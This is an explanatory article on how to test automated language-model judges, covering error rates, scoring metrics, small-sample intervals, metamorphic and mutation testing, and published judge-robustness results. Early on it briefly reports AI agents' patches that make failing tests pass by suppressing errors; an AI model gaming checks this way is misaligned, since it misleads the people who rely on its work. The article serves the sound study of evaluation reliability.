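# Testing whether an automated judge grades correctness or surface form

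## Automated judges and their two kinds of error

An automated judge is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades a piece of work. The work often comes from an AI agent, a language model that carries out a long task on its own with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Developers use judges' verdicts to compare models and to help decide what to release, as Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy*. A judge is one kind of evaluator; others, such as software tests and grading scripts, apply fixed rules.

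Fixed rules are enough to grade a task that has one right answer. A script can compare a number with an answer key, and a unit test, a short program that runs a piece of code and checks its output, can confirm that a function returns what it should. Much professional work is hard to grade this way. A financial spreadsheet may contain every correct total and still be useless to a colleague because its author typed in the totals instead of computing them with formulas. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 101 spreadsheet-building tasks, leaves 109 of its 129 criteria to a judge, including whether row labels are clear. A patch, a code change meant to repair a bug, can make a failing test pass merely by suppressing the error. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built at Google to catch such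 cases. An answer key is also a poor fit for research reports, which *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as long, diverse and open to many valid solutions.

Human experts can grade all of this, but slowly. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to reproduce published machine-learning research from scratch. An expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt, while the paper's automated judge cost about $66 per attempt. Older automatic measures are cheaper. BLEU and ROUGE score a translation or summary by the words it shares with a reference text, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, criticize them for relying on surface overlap. Model judges are meant to grade roughly as well as an expert for roughly the price of running a script, without depending on shared wording. Whether a particular judge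 avoids that dependence has to be tested.

### What the judge receives

In *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) define a judge as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation (one piece alone, two side by side, or a whole list), the criteria, the item to evaluate and, optionally, references. A judge that grades one piece at a time usually receives a prompt with the task, a rubric, the work itself and often a reference solution. The rubric is the written criteria that the work must meet to pass. The reference solution is one that the testers accept as correct, such as an expert's own workbook.

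Benchmarks differ in what they give the judge. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of the spreadsheet benchmark above, gives its judge the rubric and structured versions of the reference workbook and the agent's workbook. The judge returns a pass or fail for each criterion and, for each fail, locates and explains the fault. Starace and colleagues have their judge grade one requirement at a time, using the research paper, the full rubric and the ten most relevant files of the submission, since the whole submission is often too long. For some papers they add reference notes that only the judge receives. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, the judge uses the task, the rubrics and the report, and accepts equivalent wording where a rubric allows it. Grading each criterion separately lets researchers check the judge criterion by criterion too,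 as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) recommends for agents' long outputs.

A reference helps most where the underlying model knows little about the subject. However, Li and colleagues note that the method is only as good as the quality and variety of the references. A single reference shows only one way of doing the task, and nothing in it separates what the task requires from the habits of whoever made it. Leaving the reference out of the prompt does not fully remove this problem, because the rubric can still contain requirements drawn from the reference. When Shi and colleagues had a language model draft rubrics from reference patches, human reviewers had to loosen requirements that fitted only the reference.

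### False passes and false fails

An evaluator makes a false pass when it accepts faulty work and a false fail when it rejects correct work. Identifying either error requires a standard, usually the expert label, which is a qualified person's verdict on the same work. The letters in the table below stand for counts.

| | Expert label: correct | Expert label: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes the work** | correct pass (a) | false pass (b) |
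| **Judge fails the work** | false fail (c) | correct fail (d) |

The false-pass rate, b / (b + d), is the share of faulty work that the judge passes. The false-fail rate, c / (a + c), is the share of correct work that the judge fails. Published papers mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and the reader has to check which is which in each paper. Poeltl and colleagues use "false positive" for a satisfied criterion that the judge flags as violated, which is a false fail. Shi and colleagues use it for an invalid patch that the judge accepts, which is a false pass.

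Experts also make mistakes, so some of a judge's apparent errors will be errors in the experts' labels. When three members of Shi's team graded the same patches, each using their own rubric, they agreed only weakly. Agreement rose when pairs of them shared a rubric.

Small error rates compound when a verdict depends on many criteria. Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria, the work must meet all of them, and the judge wrongly fails 2% of satisfied criteria, each independently of the rest. A perfect piece of work then passes with probability 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. Poeltl and colleagues allow for such errors by passing a workbook if its final figures are right and the judge flags no more than one to three violations at each of four levels of importance. They calculate that a perfect workbook has a 94.6% chance of passing under this rule. The rule also produces more false passes,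 so they treat their pass rates as upper bounds.

### Four ways to score a judge

Write n for the total, a + b + c + d. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the expert label:

accuracy = (a + d) / n

Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rate on correct work and its success rate on faulty work:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [a / (a + c) + d / (b + d)]

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of passed work that is correct, and recall, the share of correct work that passes:

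F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

Cohen's kappa, the main measure in Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by luck if each kept to their own overall pass rate:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the same number as accuracy. Chance agreement is [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n².

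If a judge passes all 100 pieces of work in a set and 90 of them are correct, then a is 90, b is 10, and c and d are zero. Its accuracy is 0.90, although it catches none of the faults. Its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50, no better than a coin toss. The table compares this judge with a useful one, which gives the right verdict on 90% of correct pieces and 90% of faulty ones.

| | Passes everything; 90 correct, 10 faulty | Useful judge; 90 correct, 10 faulty | Useful judge; 50 correct, 50 faulty |
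|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The two judges have the same accuracy, and the useless one, which passes everything, has a slightly higher F1. This is because the formula for F1 omits d, the count of faulty work correctly failed. If "fail" is treated as the positive class instead, the useless judge's F1 drops from 0.95 to zero.

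Kappa exposes that judge, but it varies with the sample, from 0.59 to 0.80 for the same judge. Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly for this reason, and partly because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answer is known. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot replies to users showing psychosis, instead prefers kappa to F1, because its authors expected mostly negative verdicts. Both papers seek protection against an imbalanced sample, and balanced accuracy provides it without varying with the sample as kappa does. Kappa is still useful when the labels are unreliable and the question is how far two fallible graders agree.

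Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is a choice. In one case from Collot and colleagues, two judges screened 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75), but Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85). A team that must recheck every alarm by hand might reasonably choose B.

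For ranking agents, though, balanced accuracy has a firmer justification. If a share x of an agent's work is correct, its measured pass rate will be

(1 − false-fail rate) × x + false-pass rate × (1 − x)

Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap between two agents equals the true gap multiplied by a constant, which is twice the judge's balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 0.90, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8, and at 0.50 no gap appears.

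The derivation assumes the judge has the same error rates for both agents, which is false if the judge favours solutions that resemble the reference. Suppose two agents each get 60% of their tasks right, and the judge passes 10% of each agent's faulty work. The judge wrongly fails 5% of the correct work from the agent whose solutions look like the reference, and 25% from the other. Their measured pass rates are then 61% and 49%, a gap of 12 points between equally good agents.

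### Small samples

Expert labels are expensive, so samples tend to be small and scores from them are rough estimates. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough an estimate is. If we drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose a judge is right on 9 cases out of 10. The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 71% to 109%, which is absurd at the upper end. It rests on the central limit theorem, a result about large samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one in its place. Wilson's interval contains every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from p itself:

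|0.9 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 10)

If a judge grades 9 out of 10 answers correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from roughly 60% to 98%, so the judge could be excellent or only a little better than a coin flip. With 90 right out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%.

The relevant sample size for each error rate is the number of cases used to estimate it. In a sample of 100 pieces with ten faulty ones, only those ten can be used to estimate the false-pass rate. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, checks its judges against human-reviewed labels on 3,695 rubric judgments, but these come from only 12 reports. Judgments on the same report share its subject and style, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than it would be for 3,695 independent judgments.

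### What agreement leaves open

More labels narrow the interval but do not necessarily show which features of the work determine the verdict. Suppose experts label 100 agent attempts, and 92 of these are either correct and close to the reference or faulty and far from it. Closeness here means similarity in surface features that the rubric does not grade, such as wording, layout, naming and order of steps. A judge that measured only closeness would match the experts on those 92 and score 0.92. A judge that checked correctness but made mistakes on eight hard cases would get the same score. Only attempts that are correct but far from the reference, or faulty but close to it, can distinguish the two judges, and an ordinary sample may contain very few of them.

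Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) write in *Judge Reliability Harness* that agreement with human raters on small samples gives only "limited assurance", because it does not show how the judge will respond to a change of format, phrasing or length. Consistent verdicts across repeated runs do not establish that a judge is reliable either. Norman and colleagues observe that a judge that always preferred the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent.

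Two tests supply the missing cases. In the first, testers deliberately alter known work. They either restructure a correct solution without breaking it, which produces a correctness-preserving variant that should still pass, or add one known error to it, which produces a planted-error variant that should fail. A collection of these variants is called a perturbation suite, and the testers know the right verdict on each variant in advance. The second test uses complete, unaltered agent attempts with expert labels. Its most informative cases are valid alternatives, which are correct attempts that differ from the reference in structure or method. Yen and colleagues call the two complementary because planted errors allow precise checks of single criteria, while real attempts include the mistakes that agents actually make and solutions that may differ greatly from the reference.

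## Correctness, surface form and the verdict a judge owes

A piece of work is correct if it meets the requirements of the rubric it is graded against, and its surface form is everything about it that the rubric does not grade. The same feature can therefore be surface form in one evaluation and part of correctness in another. In their paper on *SANE*, a system that generates tests for judges, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) give the example of formatting, which does not affect whether a summary is faithful to its source but may well affect whether it is professional. Similarly, extra detail should lower a summary's score for concision but can raise its score for coverage.

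According to *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a verdict should ideally depend only on how well the work satisfies the task. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which concerns judges of software, defines robustness as invariance under changes that do not affect meaning, and bias as a systematic violation of that invariance. Invariance is only half of what a judge owes, because a judge can ignore every change of wording and still miss errors.

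### Invariance and sensitivity

Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a piece of work x. An operator is a rule for altering work. A correctness-preserving operator T changes only surface form, while an error-planting operator E puts into correct work an error that the rubric grades. The judge then has two obligations:

invariance: J(T(x)) = J(x)

sensitivity: J(E(x)) = fail, where x is correct

Testers can check invariance without knowing whether x is correct, because the check only compares two verdicts. They only need to know that T leaves x's correctness unchanged. Sensitivity requires a particular verdict, so testers must know that x was correct and that E broke it. If x was already faulty, failing E(x) is the right verdict, but it is no evidence that the judge noticed the new error.

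### Four candidates and four judges

Suppose the task is to write a short program that computes the monthly repayment on a loan, with payments due at the end of each month. The rubric has one criterion: for any positive loan, interest rate and term, the program must return the right payment to the cent. The reference solution uses the standard formula

payment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where L is the loan, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. For $200,000 at 0.5% a month over 360 months, the answer is $1,199.10. Four candidates come in:

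- **A, a near copy.** It uses the reference's formula with different variable names, and returns $1,199.10.
- **B, correct but built another way.** It simulates the loan month by month, adding interest and then subtracting a payment, and adjusts the payment until the final balance is zero. It also returns $1,199.10.
- **C, a near copy with one wrong sign.** The minus in the denominator has become a plus. It returns $857.60, which is less than the first month's interest of $1,000, so the borrower's debt would grow for ever.
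- **D, wrong and built another way.** It simulates the loan month by month but subtracts each payment before adding interest, as if payments were due at the start of the month. It returns $1,193.14.

Now give the candidates to four imaginary judges.

| Candidate | Right verdict | Always passes | Always fails | Measures resemblance | Checks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
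| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| C | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| D | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |

Each of the three bad judges gets two of the four verdicts right, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, but the obligations do, at least partly. Changing A into B preserves correctness, and changing A into C introduces an error.

| Check | Always passes | Always fails | Measures resemblance | Checks correctness |
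|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: J(B) = J(A) | met | met | broken | met |
| Sensitivity: J(C) = fail | broken | met | broken | met |
| Baseline: J(A) = pass | met | broken | met | met |

An invariance test alone would not catch a judge that passes all work. A judge that fails all work meets both obligations, since its verdict never changes with surface form and it fails everything incorrect, and only the baseline check on unaltered work catches it. Real judges can come close to failing everything. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated customer-support agent, and one small judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 clean ones. Mohammadi recommends pairing each faulty run with the clean run it came from and taking the difference between the two flag rates, which was about zero for this judge.

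The judge in the table that measures resemblance breaks both obligations, but a stricter or more lenient version could break only one. Suppose the judge scores each candidate's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1, giving A 0.98, C 0.97 and B 0.40, and passes anything above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.975, it fails both B and C, which meets sensitivity, so only an invariance test exposes it. With a cutoff of 0.35, it passes both, so only a sensitivity test exposes it. No cutoff gives the right verdict on both, because C, which is faulty, is closer to the reference than B, which is correct. Testers who run only one of the two tests will therefore miss some judges of this kind.

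The judge that measures resemblance also correctly fails D, but only because D is far from the reference. A tester who planted errors only in work that was already far from the reference would wrongly credit the judge with catching them. The tester can avoid this mistake by comparing D with B, the error-free work it was made from, which the judge also fails.

A judge that passes A and meets both obligations for every operator in a suite must correctly grade every variant that those operators can produce from A. The obligations do not constrain its verdicts on anything else. If no operator turns a formula into a simulation, how the judge grades B remains unknown.

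### Hard cases

A program that prints $1,199.10 whatever the inputs gives the right answer to the example without calculating anything. It is correct under a rubric that grades only that figure, where its method is surface form, but faulty under the loan rubric, which covers any loan. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among judges' biases, in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the final result. Ignoring those errors is a bias only when the rubric grades the reasoning.

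A judge's input has to include whatever its rubric grades, and for agents the rubric often does grade the process. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, a written procedure requires the agent to check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. An agent that skips the check may still refund the correct amount and send the same reply. A judge that receives only the customer's request and the agent's reply cannot meet the sensitivity obligation here. Its input is identical for the clean run and the faulty one, so any difference between its verdicts is chance. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, one such judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean runs they were made from just as often. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of the 100 clean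 runs.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that language models often try a wrong approach to a proof, abandon it and start again with a valid one. Human graders marked the final argument, but the paper's automated grader counted the abandoned attempt and gave some fully correct proofs a score near zero. Testers therefore need a rubric that specifies whether abandoned attempts count before they can classify inserting one as a correctness-preserving change or a planted error.

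A valid proof that takes a different route from the reference is the mathematical version of candidate B. Researchers commonly handle such proofs through instructions in the judge's prompt. A prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge that the reference is not necessarily the only valid solution. One in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tells the judge to match the steps of a different valid method to equivalent checkpoints in the marking scheme, the list of steps that earn points. A prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) makes the whole scheme advisory, so a proof need not use the same order, lemmas or technique. These instructions make the intended rubric clearer, but whether the judge follows them has to be tested.

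Marking schemes can also contain requirements drawn from the reference, as the patch rubrics did. If a scheme requires a lemma that only the reference proof needs, a judge that deducts points for omitting it is applying the scheme faithfully, and the remedy is to change the scheme before testing the judge. A task may also restrict the method on purpose. A grader prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) treats the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", but it ranks the problem's own constraints, such as forbidden tools, above both the reference and the marking scheme. If the problem forbids calculus, an otherwise correct proof that uses calculus should fail.

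Layout also counts toward correctness when the rubric grades it. If the loan rubric also required the program to define all its inputs at the top of the file, moving them to the bottom would be a planted error instead of a harmless change. Spreadsheet rubrics often include layout requirements, such as clear row labels. It is therefore unsafe to use a fixed list of harmless edits for every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao took seven types of test from the Judge Reliability Harness of Dev and colleagues and applied each to five judges, which graded faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Only 25 of the 35 combinations suited what the judge was meant to grade. That count is approximate because it comes from a panel of language-model verdicts.

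### Metamorphic testing

Both obligations come from software testing, where researchers faced the same difficulty decades earlier. A tester normally needs an oracle, a way to know the right output for a given input, but often has none. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed checking relations between outputs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a tester can swap the endpoints, run the program again and compare the lengths of the two paths.

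The relation may not hold in a network of one-way links, so a mismatch between the two distances there would not prove that the program is wrong. Where the relation does hold, the program may still return a different path of the same length, so the tester should compare distances rather than routes.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the general form of the invariance obligation, called a metamorphic relation. If two or more inputs to a program stand in one specified relation, their outputs must stand in another. For invariance, the program is the judge, the input relation is "T produced the second piece of work from the first", and the output relation is equality. The general form has the same weakness as invariance, because a program that returned a distance of 34 for every pair of points would satisfy the swap test, just as a judge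 that always passes work satisfies invariance.

### Mutation testing and the equivalent mutant

The sensitivity obligation descends from mutation testing, which Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace to a student paper of 1971. Testers make a small change to a working program, such as replacing "and" with "or" in a condition, to produce a faulty copy called a mutant. They then run the program's test suite on it. If any test gives a different result from the original, the suite has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is

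mutation score = mutants killed / non-equivalent mutants

Mutation testing examines the test suite, which is itself an evaluator. If a judge takes the place of the suite, the mutation score is the share of planted errors that the judge catches, or one minus its false-pass rate on the variants containing those errors.

*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) relies on two assumptions to connect small artificial errors to real ones. The competent programmer hypothesis holds that a programmer's faulty program is close to a correct one. The coupling effect holds that tests that catch all simple errors will also catch complex ones. There is some evidence for coupling. In one experiment that Jia and Harman describe, tests that killed all single-change mutants of a few small programs also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes.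 The competent programmer hypothesis is harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent that misunderstands its task can produce something nowhere near a correct solution.

The formula excludes equivalent mutants, which have different text from the original but behave identically. In Jia and Harman's example, a loop that counts up from 0 runs while i < 10, and the mutant runs while i ≠ 10. If nothing else in the loop changes i, both loops stop when i reaches 10, so no test can kill the mutant.

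No automatic method can remove all such cases, as Budd and colleagues prove. Suppose a method could always generate test inputs that separate a program from every mutant not equivalent to it. One could then decide whether any mutant is equivalent by running both programs on those inputs and checking whether the results agree. But program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles it for all programs, so no such method exists in general.

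Equivalent mutants are common in practice. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that they make up between 4% and 39% of mutants in real software development. Language models may produce them more often. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, found that 25% of their model's mutants were trivially equivalent to the original, compared with a typical 10% to 15% for rule-based tools.

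An equivalent mutant is a change planted as an error that does not break the work. When the judge rightly passes it, the testers wrongly record a false pass. If a quarter of a suite's planted errors were of this kind, a perfect judge would appear to catch only 75%. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which planted errors in diagrams of software systems, kept some mutants that may not have made the diagram worse, and warns that this may understate a competent judge's score. Testers can also wrongly record a false fail, when a restructuring they thought harmless breaks the work and the judge rightly fails it.

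Testers can screen out many of these cases. Foster and colleagues asked a language model whether each mutant was equivalent to its original. When it answered yes, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%. Shu and colleagues got better results by training models for the task than by prompting them.

For work that runs, confirming a planted error is easier than confirming a harmless change. A single loan on which C's payment differs from A's proves that the wrong sign is a real fault. To show that B is equivalent to A, a tester must establish that they agree on every loan, and no number of trial runs does that. Here algebra can. After n months of interest and payments, B's balance is

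L(1 + r)^n − payment × ((1 + r)^n − 1) / r

Setting this to zero and solving for the payment gives the reference formula. Large programs and research reports usually have no such proof, so testers have to rely on trial runs or reviewers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine the two traditions in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, using mutants to measure how many kinds of fault a set of metamorphic relations can detect.

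### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied these ideas to language software with a method called CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect and checks that the output moves accordingly.

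Their clearest examples come from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment, but it changed the output of Google's commercial system in 20.8% of cases. The same system's score also rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of tests that added a negative phrase such as "You are lame.", which should not make a tweet more positive.

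The three types correspond closely to the three checks in the loan example. Minimum functionality tests serve as the baseline check and catch a system that gives the same answer to everything. Directional tests, though, vary in strictness. The sentiment tests above require only that a score not move the wrong way. Others require a particular verdict, just as the sensitivity obligation requires a pass/fail judge to fail the spoiled work. For example, when a system is tested on spotting duplicate questions and testers change a name in only one of the two questions, it must answer that they are not duplicates. Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabeled tweets.

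### How MAWILE specifies an operator

Deciding whether an operator preserves correctness takes judgment, and an unstated assumption can ruin a test. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool for auditing judges in which every operator has a written specification. Each specification states which part of the evaluation to alter, when the operator applies, how to generate the variant, how the old and new verdicts should relate, and how to validate the result. Specifications for two operators in the loan example might read as follows.

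| | Rebuild as a monthly simulation | Reverse one sign |
|---|---|---|
| Part to alter | The submitted program | The submitted program |
| Applies when | The rubric leaves the method open | The original passes and the sign affects the payment |
| Generation | A language model rewrites the program | A script swaps a minus for a plus |
| Expected verdict | Same as before | Fail |
| Validation | Algebraic proof, or agreement on many loans | One loan on which the payment changes |

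MAWILE's catalogue contains 16 invariant operators and 7 directional ones. The operators can alter the submitted work, the task, the rubric or the judge's instructions. One directional operator adds a requirement to the task, which makes correct work faulty without changing it. Converting an answer to another format is an invariant operator, but breaking a format that the task requires is a directional one.

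MAWILE applies directional operators only to work that the judge originally passed or, on a numerical scale, scored above the minimum, because the lowest verdict cannot fall. It does not use them when a judge compares two answers, because the better answer can be made worse and still be the better of the two. MAWILE also has the judge grade each unaltered item several times, to separate the effect of a change from ordinary variation between runs. Consistency across repeated runs is a poor guide to whether a judge ignores changes that should not matter. When choosing between pairs of answers to search queries, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of repeated runs, but on 14% to 16% of variants that should have made no difference.

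A language model can propose the operators for a given judge, and the user can edit its plan. In the paper's worked example, the judge graded conversations from 1 to 10, and the model left out changes in length because the rubric included the depth of a response. The judge caught none of the planted format violations. How much this counts against the judge depends on whether its rubric covered format.

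The results closest to a plain pass or fail come from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems for which the judge decided whether an answer and its justification were correct. Hassell and colleagues had two language models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3, each write a set of variants using the same operators.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Planted faults caught, Qwen variants | Planted faults caught, Kimi variants |
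|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.7% | 41% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3–0.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 3.6–3.9% | 10% | 9% |

The most accurate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hardly reacted to harmless edits but missed between a third and a half of the planted faults. This weakness would not have been visible from its accuracy on ordinary answers and its near-perfect invariance. Some of the misses may be due to flaws in the tests, however. With the same judge and operators, changing the model that wrote the variants moved the catch rate by 19 points. A separate language model had checked the variants that needed a judgment about meaning, but such a check can also let through a planted fault that doesn't affect anything the rubric grades.

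## Variants that change structure and keep correctness

Changes that preserve correctness range from a single blank line to a different method of solving the same task. Deeper changes reveal more about how a judge will treat unfamiliar work, but it is harder to verify that the result is still correct. The table orders the changes from shallow to deep.

| Change | Usual check | How a broken variant can get through |
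|---|---|---|
| Spacing and layout | A script strips the spaces and compares the texts | Spacing sometimes carries meaning, as indentation does in Python |
| Paraphrase | A second model or a person compares the meanings | A new phrase drops a qualifier or a required keyword |
| Length | A script counts words, then a model or person compares the facts | The long version adds a claim, or the short one loses one |
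| Names and comments in code | The tester compiles and runs the program | The trial runs miss the case that broke |
| Order of steps | A model or person confirms that the steps are independent | A step now comes before something it relies on |
| Merged or split steps | A script counts steps, then a model or person compares the actions | The merged step omits an action |
| Method | A proof, many trial runs or a fresh expert grade | The two methods agree on every input tried but not on all inputs |

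### Layout, paraphrase and length

The Judge Reliability Harness covers the first three rows. Dev and colleagues released this open-source tool through the research institute RAND in February 2026. RAND's *Reliability Tests* defines three layout edits: extra blank lines, extra spaces within sentences, and tabs or indentation at the start of lines. A fourth edit paraphrases the response, and two more expand or condense it while keeping the facts. The harness also sends the judge exact duplicates of the original as a baseline. Of two further tests with other aims, one is a label flip, which reverses the meaning of a response so that the right verdict changes. The other is a "synthetic ordinal" test, in which a model writes new responses to fit each level of a numerical scale.

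In the published experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote the variants and Gemini 3 Pro checked that each had its intended label. When Gemini raised a safety error, GPT-4o mini also checked the variants, so the same model could write a faulty variant and approve it. The researchers then reviewed the variants and accepted them without edits.

Dev and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on four benchmarks. In HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a chatbot's reply is safe. In PERSUADE, it scores school students' essays from 1 to 6. AgentHarm has its own tests, described below. The other three benchmarks used about ten items per test, although some HarmBench percentages, such as 53.33%, are impossible with ten items and would fit fifteen. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the intended label, averaged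 over the four judges.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered duplicates | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Extra blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |
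| New essay for each score | 68.0% | not run | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than paraphrase, except on FORTRESS. But a judge that was wrong about the original and stays wrong also loses the point, so a low score in this table does not necessarily mean that the edit did harm. The fair comparison is with the duplicates, and there the conclusion holds clearly only on HarmBench, where layout edits lowered scores by 7 to 18 points and paraphrase did not lower them. On PERSUADE, the judges matched the intended score for only 37.5% of unaltered essays and did better on two of the three layout edits. On FORTRESS, paraphrase lowered scores by 26 points and layout edits by at most 11.

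The PERSUADE result also depends on the measure used. Paraphrased essays have more exact matches than any layout variant, but the misses are larger. Averaged over the four judges, the distance from the intended score is 0.95 points for paraphrase, 1.30 for blank lines, 0.68 for indentation and 0.50 for extra spaces, compared with 0.83 for duplicates. Blank lines are worst on both measures, while indentation and extra spaces look harmless.

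The paraphrases may have caused some of the drop on FORTRESS. A model that avoids repeating dangerous material may write a milder version, which deserves a different verdict. The label flips may have a similar problem. The judges gave the intended verdict on half of the FORTRESS flips, which is no better than chance, but incomplete reversals would produce the same result as judges that missed the change.

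No judge led on every benchmark. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on HarmBench and FORTRESS, and its cost per point of accuracy was less than a twentieth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro led narrowly on PERSUADE.

A sample of ten variants can reveal only large faults. If a judge changes its verdict on half of all variants, the chance of seeing no change in ten is about one in a thousand. If it changes one verdict in ten, that chance is 35%. Seeing no change in ten variants is weak evidence of robustness, because the 95% interval for the true rate still extends to 28%. Drops in accuracy are just as hard to establish. If an edit had no systematic effect, five changed verdicts would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, so it takes six changes out of ten, all from right to wrong, to pass the usual 5% significance threshold. Averaging over four judges helps less than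 it seems to, because all four graded the same items.

### Edited agent transcripts

For AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful requests, the harness edits transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. One model plans which messages to change, a second rewrites them, and a third keeps a running summary to keep the edits consistent. The harness edits transcripts until they violate the rubric for one test and produces transcripts that should pass for the other. RAND describes the second test as preserving or minimally editing transcripts that already pass, but the paper describes steering transcripts toward the rubric, which could include repairing a faulty one. If a judge fails a repaired transcript, the repair may have been incomplete.

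Human reviewers changed messages in 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to fail, mainly because GPT-4o's safety guardrails interfered with the edits it was writing, and in only 2 of the 16 meant to pass. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as a judge because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score.

| Judge | Faulty transcripts failed | Good transcripts passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
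| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) | 91% |

Opus and Gemini have the same accuracy, but Opus made five false passes and one false fail, while Gemini made two false passes and four false fails. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that Opus passes more violations and Gemini fails more good work.

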